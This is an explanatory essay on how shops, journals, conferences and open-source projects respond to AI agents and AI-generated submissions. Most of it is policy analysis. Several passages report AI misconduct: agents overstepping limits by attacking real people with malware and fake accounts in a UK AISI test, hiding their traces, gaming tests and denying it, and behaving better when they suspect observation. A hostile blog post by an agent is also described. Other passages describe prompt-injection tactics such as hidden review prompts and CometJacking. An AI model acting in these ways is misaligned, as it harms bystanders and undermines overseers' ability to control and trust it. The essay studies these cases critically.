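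A signature identifies the agent but doesn't show what its user wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, records that in signed digital "mandates". If the woman with the water jug is at her computer, the agent shows her the filter and the price, and she signs a cart mandate for that exact purchase. If she wants to go for her walk, she first signs an intent mandate, such as "a filter for this jug, under $40, by Friday", and the agent may buy anything that meets those conditions. A separate payment mandate shows the bank that an agent was involved and whether she was present.

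OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. Under it, the agent passes the shop a payment token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount, so even a confused or dishonest agent can't spend more than that.

These protocols replace some of what the password used to show, but they only help where both sides use them. They also don't oblige a shop to admit anybody, so Amazon could use a valid signature from Muse to block it more reliably than before.

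They also leave most mistakes unresolved. If the agent pays $60, the intent mandate proves that it exceeded its instructions. If it pays $35 for a filter that meets the written conditions but doesn't fit the jug, the mandate proves that she agreed. The hardest case is when a seller tricks the agent. The lecture slides *Delegating to Machines* describe commands hidden as white text on a white page, and an attack called CometJacking, in which one click on a poisoned link makes the agent steal data from connected services. Every signature could still be valid after such an attack.

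Existing law only partly covers mistakes by shopping agents. US law limits a credit card holder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but if she authorised an agent to shop for her, her bank may argue that she also authorised its mistaken purchase. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, recognises contracts that software makes without human review. Under the Act, a person can undo some errors she makes while dealing with a shop's automated system if the system gave her no chance to correct them, but the Act does not clearly cover errors by her own agent.

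The law of agency can sometimes make a human agent pay when she exceeds her instructions. But as the same slides point out, a legal agent has to be a person, and an AI system cannot be sued. If a court follows the Ninth Circuit and treats the AI agent as the user's tool, the agent's mistakes look like the user's own, as though she had clicked on the wrong filter herself. The reasoning that protected Perplexity from Amazon could therefore leave Perplexity's customers paying for the agent's mistakes. They might still sue the developer over a defective product, which the Ninth Circuit did not rule out, but few people will do that over a $35 filter.

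For small purchases, a right to return the goods is more useful than a theory of liability. In Britain and the EU, buyers can cancel most online orders within 14 days without giving a reason, so the shop does not have to work out whether the buyer or her software chose badly. The right does not cover concert tickets for a fixed date or most travel bookings, where a mistake can cost far more.

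## Academic submission: when writing a paper no longer takes effort

Just as shops rely on returns being tedious, journals and academic conferences have relied on the much greater effort of writing a paper to limit submissions. Most let anyone submit a paper for free, although *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) found fees at 113 of 500 economics journals. Editors then ask other researchers to review the paper, usually without pay. This worked because a paper took months to write, and few people would spend that long on one that was unlikely to be accepted.

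Editors also took a fluent, well-organised manuscript as evidence of good research, which is why *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) calls the written paper a "proof of work". The effort of writing was an intake filter (anything that limits how many submissions reach human readers). Journals never listed this effort among their requirements, and AI has now removed most of it.

### When it pays to submit

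An author has reason to submit a paper if

p × V > c,

where p is the chance of acceptance, V is what acceptance is worth to her, and c is what the paper costs her to produce. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a model of journals, uses almost the same condition.

Suppose 1,000 authors each have an idea for a paper. Their chances of acceptance are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and each values acceptance at 100 points. If the effort of writing a paper is equivalent to losing 20 points, only the 600 authors with a chance above 0.2 submit. Their average chance is 0.35, so 210 of their papers are acceptable. If AI reduces the effort to 2 points, the 960 authors with a chance above 0.02 submit. Their average chance is 0.26, so about 250 of their papers are acceptable.

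| Cost of a paper | Submissions | Acceptable papers | Readings per acceptable paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 600 | 210 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 800 | 240 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 960 | 250 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 250 | 4.0 |

The fall from 20 to 2 brings in 40 more acceptable papers, but reviewers have to read 360 more submissions to find them, or nine for each. The number of readings per extra acceptable paper rises from about seven between 20 and 10 to about 17 between 10 and 2. The 40 papers are still a gain, and some of them may come from researchers who had a good result but write English slowly.

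The illustration is optimistic because it limits each author to one paper. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models authors who write more papers as each one takes less effort. In its model, an author whose effort per paper falls to a tenth writes ten times as many papers, if readers treat her work as they did before.

In *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), reviewers also react, volunteering according to how much their time is likely to contribute to science. In the illustration, the share of acceptable papers falls from 35% to 26%, so an hour of reviewing achieves less just when journals need more hours. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, point out that journals don't pay reviewers, so they can't attract more by raising wages. In their models, more submissions make reviewing less accurate, which in turn attracts more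 submissions. Suppose overworked reviewers decide one paper in five by guesswork and accept a quarter of those. Even a hopeless paper then has a 5% chance of acceptance, which is worth 5 units of effort to its author. She wouldn't submit it if that took 20 units, but she would if it took 2.

In Kuhle's model, a flood of papers also leads readers to ignore newcomers and to trust well-known authors without checking their work. A reader can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it because of who wrote it. Suppose she gains 1 from a correct result, loses 2 from relying on a wrong one, and gives up 0.2 to check. She should check any author whose papers are right between 20% and 90% of the time, ignore those below that range and trust those above it. If the extra papers make her time scarcer, so that she gives up 0.5 to check, the range shrinks to between 50% and 75%.

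Reviewers already judge papers partly by who wrote them. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when they saw only the name of its Nobel laureate co-author, 48% when they saw no name, and 65% when they saw only a junior co-author's name.

### Limits at arXiv

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computing post papers on the arXiv server before peer review. Moderators look at the submissions but don't review them in depth. Monthly submissions passed 30,000 for the first time in March 2026, more than double the 2020 level, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

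In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers (opinion pieces) unless they had already passed peer review. 404 Media reported that arXiv had been getting hundreds of surveys a month. These papers need no experiments, so most of the work was in the writing, and AI made them easy to produce sooner than other kinds of papers.

The second limit applies to newcomers. A university email address used to be enough for a first submission, but since 21 January 2026, an established arXiv author in the same field has to endorse the newcomer. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish (Library Learning Space, 2026). The rule also makes it harder for capable outsiders who don't know anyone in the field to submit.

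In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they have not checked. The evidence has to be "incontrovertible", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the AI telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Invented references are common. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), by Zhenyue Zhao, arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg and others, examined 111 million references in four repositories and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented ones for 2025 alone.

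Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, welcomed the aim but doubted that arXiv could police the ban. Thousands of manuscripts a year may qualify, and staff would have to judge each case and hear appeals. If they pursue only a few, authors have little reason to worry.

The intake model gives an idea of how often arXiv would have to ban authors. Suppose an author loses 100 from a ban, as much as she gains from an acceptance. To raise the burden of submitting a careless paper from 2 back to 20, the chance of a ban would have to be 18%. A 1% chance would raise it only to 3. An author can avoid the risk by checking her references, which is the point of the rule, but she can also get AI to check them and submit a paper free of invented references without having read it.

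Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that tools for catching AI-written papers have a "short useful lifetime" because AI improves and authors adapt. He said the number of submissions held back for a closer look had risen even faster than the rejection rate, which strains staff and volunteers. Under the penalty as originally announced, banned authors would later need peer review before posting anything, but Sigurðsson said this applies only in some cases and typically ends after three accepted papers.

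### What conferences demand of authors

Peer-reviewed conferences have more people reading submissions than arXiv does, but require far more work from each reader. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received roughly 25,000 papers in 2026, which needed about 80,000 reviews.

Another machine-learning conference, ICLR, required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of AI for its 2026 meeting and held them responsible for whatever the AI produced. Its organisers desk-reject papers (turn them down without completing the review) for extensive undisclosed AI use or invented references. They use AI-text detectors only to choose which papers to examine. An area chair, who oversees the reviews, must then find concrete evidence, because the detectors sometimes flag honest work.

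ICLR's organisers also found possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of the same paper. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by ICML program chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes a similar problem. ICML requires related papers by the same author to cite and discuss each other, so that reviewers can see what each one adds. If someone abuses the system, ICML may reject all papers by anyone listed as an author on the offending paper, including a group leader who knew nothing about the abuse.

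ICML also requires authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer for each paper they submit, so a surge in submissions brings in more reviewers. However, an author who uses AI to write her papers can also use it to write her reviews.

### Two policies for reviewers

ICML needed a rule on AI in reviewing, and researchers disagreed about what it should be. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 500 past reviewers, of whom 74 replied. About 40% strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred allowing some use, but with so few replies, that difference could easily be chance. About half wanted their own papers reviewed by people without AI.

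ICML created two policies on AI use for reviewers. Policy A prohibits it. Policy B lets reviewers use AI to understand a paper, find related work and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper or suggest points for the review. Authors can require Policy A for their papers, but those who do must be willing to follow it themselves if they also review.

Policy B is hard to enforce. When reviewers are allowed to polish their text with AI, a detector can't distinguish a polished review from one that AI wrote entirely. Policy B also requires reviewers to use only AI services that protect confidential papers, but Agarwal and colleagues concede that they can't realistically check this.

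Policy A is easier to enforce because any sign of AI use is a breach. ICML also assigned it only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either policy was fine, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues.

### A message only software would follow

ICML used a hidden-instruction watermark to catch reviewers who broke Policy A. The watermark is text that people can't see, placed in a document so that an AI reading it leaves a recognisable trace in its output.

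1. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random and hid an instruction in the PDF telling an AI to include both in its review.
3. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the two phrases usually came with it. In tests before the deadline, most models obeyed the instruction more than 80% of the time.
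4. The organisers looked for each paper's two phrases in its reviews. A person then read every match, in case the reviewer was only reporting the hidden text.

An honest reviewer is extremely unlikely to use both phrases by chance. The list contains about 14.5 billion pairs. If an honest review includes five of the phrases, which make ten pairs, the chance that one of those is the pair hidden in that paper is about 1 in 1.4 billion. Across 80,000 such reviews, the chance of any false match is about 1 in 18,000. ICML's own figure for all the reviews under Policy A together is 1 in 10,000.

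This is much stronger evidence than a chess z-score, which depends on a model of how honest people play. ICML's organisers drew the phrases themselves, so they knew the probability of a chance match. The base rate hardly matters either, because the expected number of false matches is close to zero however few reviewers cheat. But the figure covers only chance matches. If a reviewer let a student write the review and the student used a chatbot, the match would be real, although the reviewer might not have known.

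The search found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers for which 398 of these reviewers were the nominated reviewers, so their co-authors lost the papers too. ICML also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because the search had flagged more than half of their reviews.

Agarwal and colleagues admit that the watermark is easy to evade and that the method was public for almost the whole review period. A reviewer could remove the hidden text or reword the chatbot's answer, so the search may have caught only the most careless reviewers. If four in five of the careless reviews carried the phrases, there were about 1,000 such reviews. Nobody knows how many other reviewers reworded the chatbot's text.

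### Who hid the instruction?

The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that some authors were also caught using hidden instructions, trying to make AI tools write favourable reviews of their papers. This only works on reviewers who let AI do the judging, which both of ICML's policies forbid. ICML treats such instructions as abuse and may impose the same penalty, rejecting every paper by every author involved.

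A reviewer who finds hidden text in a paper may not be able to tell whether the author or the conference put it there. This happened in 2026 at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. NeurIPS lets reviewers use chatbots for background research but prohibits uploading the papers, which are confidential. To enforce the ban, its organisers also hid instructions in the papers.

Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, saw one of these instructions when he converted a paper to a Word document. He rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put the text there, but changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper. Other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason without finding out they were mistaken. The organising committee says it tells reviewers who ask about the text not to penalise the paper, but this doesn't help if a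 reviewer never asks.

Auer also objects more broadly that a trap presumes bad faith. "You do not build a healthy reviewing culture by treating your reviewers as suspects," he wrote. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, said researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI-written reviews. The objection is stronger against NeurIPS than against ICML, which acted only on reviews by people who had agreed to a complete ban when a more permissive policy was available. Even at ICML, the rejections also affected those reviewers' co-authors.

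NeurIPS's watermark may also produce more false positives. One of the phrases The Transmitter lists is "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey said she found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If NeurIPS used the same phrases in every paper, ICML's calculation doesn't apply to it, and a reviewer who had seen the prompt once could remove the phrases from every review. The committee declined to discuss the details because that would make the method less effective.

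### Why curl stopped paying for bugs

Volunteers who maintain free software have a similar problem. Daniel Stenberg leads the small team behind curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions and has perhaps 30 billion installations. The project used to pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one.

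Finding a flaw in curl used to take skill and time, and about one report in six was real. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) summarises a talk in which Stenberg said the figure had fallen to one in 20 or 30 because people were asking chatbots to find a flaw and sending in whatever came back. A May 2025 report described a function that doesn't exist in curl and included faked output from a debugging tool. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it.

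The intake model explains why people kept sending such reports. A report with a 1 in 25 chance of earning $500 is worth $20 on average, which is too little to justify studying the code for a day but more than enough to justify typing a question into a chatbot.

Stenberg first made reporters state on the submission form whether AI had helped them. After three or four reports, people stopped admitting it, since telling the truth could only make the team more suspicious and a lie was hard to prove. He also banned reporters, but they could open a new account the next day, so shaming them in public worked a little better.

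The curl project stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". Two weeks later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, wrote that there were fewer reports, though some were still AI-written junk and it was too early to draw conclusions. Reporters could still hope for public credit, which may be enough to motivate them when a report takes almost no effort to send. A maintainer in the audience at Stenberg's talk said his project had never paid rewards, yet its reports had risen by 600%.

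The reports changed in March. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that almost all were written with AI, and that 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities, which was as good as the rate before AI. Better AI models are more likely to be the main cause than the end of the bounty, because the maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and many other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Ending the bounty may still have discouraged some bad reporters.

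### When the submissions are good

The improvement in quality made the maintainers' work harder. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day. On one Thursday it got 18, as many as it would have received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*.

The team can close a false report once someone recognizes it as false. For a real one, a maintainer has to assess how serious the flaw is, write a patch, find when the flaw was introduced, and publish an advisory. At the 2025 pace of roughly one report every two days, with one in 25 real, the team would confirm about seven vulnerabilities a year. At one report a day with 15% real, it would confirm about 55. The number of reports has doubled, but the number of flaws to fix has grown more than sevenfold. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on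 them and that his wife had become worried about his hours.

*curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the team would take July off from security reports and close the submission form until 3 August. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) described the month as a great relief with virtually no downsides, though he could not yet know whether attackers had benefited. The pause didn't reduce the number of flaws, and its risk soon became clear. On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which she had found with an AI scanning service. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Leaving that report unread for a month would have been much more serious than a month's delay at a journal.

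For the same reason, Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore anything AI had a part in. His *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes an email from the Anthropic service on 5 November that listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found only four useless, but most of the other 41 were problems that no user had ever run into. The team had to read all 45 reports to learn this, and AI-written reports are long. Since 26 October, curl has handled all but the most serious flaws in public so that outsiders can help, which also lets attackers read about these flaws sooner.

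The same thing can happen with papers. Suppose AI also improves the research, so that the 1,000 authors' chances range from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 0.5. At a cost of 2, 980 of them submit, and about 500 of the papers are acceptable. That is a larger share than before AI, but reviewers have to read 980 papers instead of 600. If the journal has room for only 210, it must also reject 290 acceptable papers. Many of those will go to another journal, whose reviewers will have to read them too.

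AI could do some of the reading, but *Certification under Cheap Generation* concludes that faster checking shortens the wait only if it saves more human time than the additional submissions use up. An automated check for errors can remove flawed papers but not correct ones that hardly matter, so people still have to read those.

### Giving reviewers less to read

Several proposals would change what authors submit. Kostakos suggests a brief of 1,500 words and an appendix of any length that software can verify. Reviewers would read the brief to decide whether the research was worth pursuing, and AI would check the experiments. Many security reports already include something like this appendix, a script called a reproducer that maintainers can run to trigger the flaw. The script is good evidence even if AI wrote it in a minute, but the maintainers still have to decide whether the flaw matters.

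*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) simulates a conference in which other authors first sort short summaries, and only the more promising papers get full reviews. If sorting a summary is twice as error-prone as a full review, a paper that ranks between the top 3% and the top 10% still gets in 90.5% of the time, or 85.8% if sorting is three times as error-prone. Nobody has measured the real error rate. Twenty people sort each summary, at ten an hour, which takes two hours of people's time per paper, or about 50,000 hours for a conference the size of ICML. The sorting therefore saves labour only if it replaces a lot of full reviews.

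A quota would limit submissions directly. Lawford (2026) notes in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* that authors who may submit only a few papers have to choose their best. Each submission uses up a place, so authors again have a reason to hold back weaker papers, but an author with an unusually good year has to hold back good ones too. A quota also works only if one author can't submit under several identities.

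If journals leave the judging to AI instead, they risk losing the papers that disagree with it. Kuhle considers a yes-or-no question on which a share s of papers copy an AI's answer. The other papers are independent, and each is right with probability q. When the AI is wrong, most papers are right only if q(1 − s) > 1/2. If q is 80%, this holds only while fewer than 37.5% of papers copy the AI.

Now suppose an AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with it but only a fraction r of those that don't. The limit becomes

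s < 1 − 1/(q(1 + r)).

If the referee accepts half of the dissenting papers, the limit falls to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter, the AI's mistake prevails even if nobody copies it. The simplest remedy in the model is to keep a server where researchers can post papers without review, so that the dissenting ones remain available. arXiv is the obvious candidate, but it now requires computer science surveys to pass peer review first, and if AI does the reviewing, it would filter those surveys too.

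## Penalties and unwritten norms: what deters people but not software

A ban deters only if the person behind the account loses something by it. A one-year ban from arXiv hurts a researcher who will want to post her next paper under the same name, but a ban from curl meant little to people who could open another account. Most rule systems also depend on participants understanding what a rule is for, because nobody writes down everything a decent participant already knows not to do.

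### The price of a new account

Economists usually describe deterrence with a condition that goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). For someone who weighs only gains and losses, a penalty deters if

q × F > g,

where q is the chance that someone catches her, F is what the penalty costs her, and g is what she gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose a seller on an online marketplace can make $100 by breaking a rule once, and the marketplace catches one offence in five. If she has regular customers, so that losing her account would cost her $1,000, the expected penalty is $200 and she is better off obeying. A seller whose agent trades from a throwaway account has no regular customers to lose, so a ban costs her only the price of a new account. If that price is $2, as it once was for a ready-made League of Legends account, the expected penalty is 40 cents. Hiring more investigators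 wouldn't deter her, because even if the marketplace caught every offence, she would pay $2 each time to make $100.

Taking back the gain works better. The seller then keeps the $100 only if she gets away with it, so the condition becomes q × F > (1 − q) × g. For a gain of $100, the marketplace has to catch more than the following share of offences:

| Cost of losing the account | If the seller keeps the gain | If the marketplace takes it back |
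|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 9% |
| $200 | 50% | 33% |
| $20 | Impossible | 83% |
| $2 | Impossible | 98% |

Poker sites already confiscate bots' balances, but an operator who cashes out every day leaves little to take. The marketplace could instead ask each seller for a $600 deposit. If it caught one offence in five, the expected penalty would be $120, which is enough to deter offences, but honest newcomers who can't spare $600 would have to stay away.

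### Reaching the principal

Closing an agent's account is a deterrent only if the person or company behind the agent cares about the loss and can control what the agent does, and the institution can find them. Knight Capital met all three conditions when its trading software went wrong, and it paid the SEC $12 million. The Siberian poker group met none of them from a poker site's point of view, because a ban applied to the person who had lent the group her identity documents.

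Professions are well placed to deter misconduct because members spend years earning a credential that their colleagues can revoke. A writer in Actuarial Review imagined AI agents completing actuaries' exams for them and supposed that the profession would quickly identify and discipline the agents' creators, then added, "wouldn't they?" The doubt seems fair, because the profession would have to detect the cheating before it could punish anyone.

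If an institution can't find the principal, it can sometimes ask the company that supplies the model or hosts the agent to cut her off. This doesn't work if the principal runs a freely downloadable model on her own computer. Even a principal who is easy to find may learn of a breach only after it has happened, and then the penalty can improve only how she supervises her next agent.

### A complaint against a volunteer

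Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 its volunteers had an open request for a minor speed improvement, labelled "Good first issue". Software projects use that label for easy tasks on which newcomers can learn to contribute. PC Gamer reports that this task was open only to human contributors.

An account called crabby-rathbun submitted code for it anyway. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the submission. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes what followed. The account replied, "Judge the code, not the coder," and linked to a blog post, dated 11 February, that attacked Shambaugh by name for gatekeeping. The account later published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it.

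The news site Ars Technica then published a second false account of Shambaugh. In a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he pointed out that its coverage of the story included quotations he had never written. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated them.

Nobody has established how much of this the agent did by itself. The code was clearly AI-generated, according to Willison, and the account appeared to run on OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent work with little supervision. He thought such an agent might well write the attack unprompted, but that an operator could also easily have told it to. Shambaugh asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and the operator later did. An anonymous explanation can't settle the question, because an operator who had ordered the attack would have good reason to blame the software.

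A person who published the attack under their own name would have trouble getting code accepted by other projects whose maintainers had read it. That risk normally keeps disappointed contributors polite, but the operator was anonymous and didn't face it, no matter who thought of the attack.

The maintainers had set this job aside so that a person could learn from doing it, and even perfect code from an agent would have defeated that purpose. "Judge the code, not the coder" is a sensible principle for most contributions, but it was a weak complaint about this one.

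### A test that reached real people

In the next case, the agents acted for a public body with a reputation to lose, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well several models could break into a small simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to act as people intend, needed to be told.

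In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of the model's 43. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in a single run.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most severe case. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer to accept it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the project had no link to the test, but the model had concluded that a machine on the simulated network downloaded software from it. An outside developer ran other code from the agent on an isolated system and warned the maintainers,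 who never accepted the change. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

AISI found no resulting harm but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. The institute had good reason to stop the attack, but it was not watching the run. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and shut everything down within an hour. AISI has since started building monitoring that can block actions during a test, and staff must now justify giving agents internet access.

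Anthropic first responded in August by calling for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In its October assessment, it called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic also accepted in that assessment that the faulty instructions had made it very difficult, if not impossible, to succeed within the rules, but said it had never before seen a model try this kind of deception on real people. It added that the safeguards on its publicly released Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

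### From a chess game to teams of agents

AI models had broken rules to complete a task before, with less at stake. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), the nonprofit Palisade Research told models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 sometimes tried to tamper with the game's files instead of finding better moves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. All four models are long out of date. The instruction also didn't mention tampering, although human players would know without being told that they may not rearrange the pieces to win.

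Better models didn't solve the problem. In July 2026, AISI reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

An agent may also cheat because another one did. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault. The instructions forbade code written to get past the faulty test.

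In the first experiment, agents worked alone and 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions, each marked "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

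The 94% comes from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and other models gave different results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

Human institutions often publicise punishments to discourage others. In Vaid's label experiments, most agents copied a cheat even when the record showed that it had been refused. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34%) cheated. With an empty record, 33% cheated, so the rejected examples may have added little cheating there, but they clearly didn't deter the agents. A rejected cheat also leaves working code in the record for the next agent to see.

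Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. If cheats were scattered at random, an agent would have a 50% chance of seeing at least one when 11% of agents cheat, and an 88% chance when 30% do. However, when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always persist.

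Warnings from other agents deterred cheating more than rejections did. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A warning from one honest teammate, with no penalty behind it, cut that to 12, and a second warning cut it to two. But when the cheat had already been accepted into the record, 82% still cheated after a warning, so the agents gave more weight to what the system had accepted than to a teammate's disapproval.

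### Knowing the norm and breaking it

These agents may lack the norms that people bring to a rule, or they may be able to state the norms and still not follow them. An institution can write down a norm that agents lack, but that won't be enough for agents that can already state it but don't follow it.

The best evidence comes from replays of the AISI incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the task on a simulated internet, starting from the model's summary of its work just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information that stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack, or at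 least prepared to, in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

The model could state the norm, but facts that should have triggered it made no difference, while a plain prohibition stopped most attacks. A written rule helps, but most of Vaid's agents broke theirs after seeing a cheat accepted.

Mythos 5 even used the norm as an excuse, reasoning that no responsible test would require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. This was one of 15 kinds of bad argument that Järviniemi and colleagues collected from models for thinking the maintainer was simulated, all of which favoured carrying on. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model's conclusions depend on what would let it finish the task, but they lack the training information that could confirm this.

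Anthropic's own replays suggest that considering harm to people deters a model more before an attack than during one. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, a similar edit led it to stop in only 5% of replays. The norm seems to have been available to the model, but the model rarely applied it before attacking.

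The gap between words and actions is less clear in other models. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three showed a clear gap. All this evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, and the matplotlib agent may have misunderstood its label in a more ordinary way.

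Newer models attack less, but the reason is uncertain. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often that somebody was testing their alignment. They may have better norms, or they may hold back only when they think they are being watched. If they are reacting to being watched, monitoring would deter agents after all, but only where they expect it.

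When Mythos 5 did hold back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account. Sign-up checks, which look trivial compared with a ban, were preventing some of the behavior that AISI had expected the model's training to prevent.

### Agents that obey the law

If penalties can't deter an agent, its developer could try to build in obedience to the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agents refuse to break a broad set of laws, even on their principals' instructions. The law would place duties on the agents themselves, without treating them as legal persons. This would help most when the principal can't be found or wants the law broken.

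Requiring the agent to obey the law would not have helped matplotlib much, because a project's label is not a law and a nasty blog post is often legal. To protect the project, the agent would also have had to follow local rules, such as a website's terms or a notice from volunteers.

Local rules are easy to forge. A dishonest shop could hide a notice saying that visitors must buy the most expensive water filter, and an agent that obeyed every notice would comply. But an agent that ignored all notices would miss legitimate ones, such as matplotlib's label. It therefore has to work out who wrote a notice and whether that person had the authority to make the rule. The NeurIPS reviewers who found hidden text in papers could not always do this.

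The law may be unclear, as it was when two courts disagreed about Perplexity's shopping agent. An agent would have had to either refuse to buy the filter until the appeal was over or predict the result. Offences that depend on intent raise a further problem, the same one that made spoofing by software so hard to define.

A commitment to the law also doesn't help an agent that gets the facts wrong. Mythos 5 could have accepted every law against hacking and still attacked, because it had persuaded itself that its target was part of the exercise. Developers could make such reasoning harder by having agents follow the letter of each rule, but then an agent would refuse to help put Fuller's truck on its pedestal in the park. An agent that follows a rule's purpose has to decide what the purpose is, and may choose one that lets it finish its task.

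Finally, a principal who wants a rule broken can choose an agent that will break it, or retrain a freely downloadable model to do so. In response, an institution could admit only agents that carry a trusted developer's signature, but an unsigned agent can still fill in the form as if it were a person.

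## What each kind of response has achieved

An institution that can't count on agents to follow its rules has to change something it controls, such as who may enter, what entry costs or whom it can punish. The institutions described so far have tried or considered seven kinds of response, often several at once. Six of them restore or replace a human limit that the old rules relied on, and the seventh, open admission, gives that limit up.

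| Response | Human limit it restores or replaces | What it costs honest participants | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
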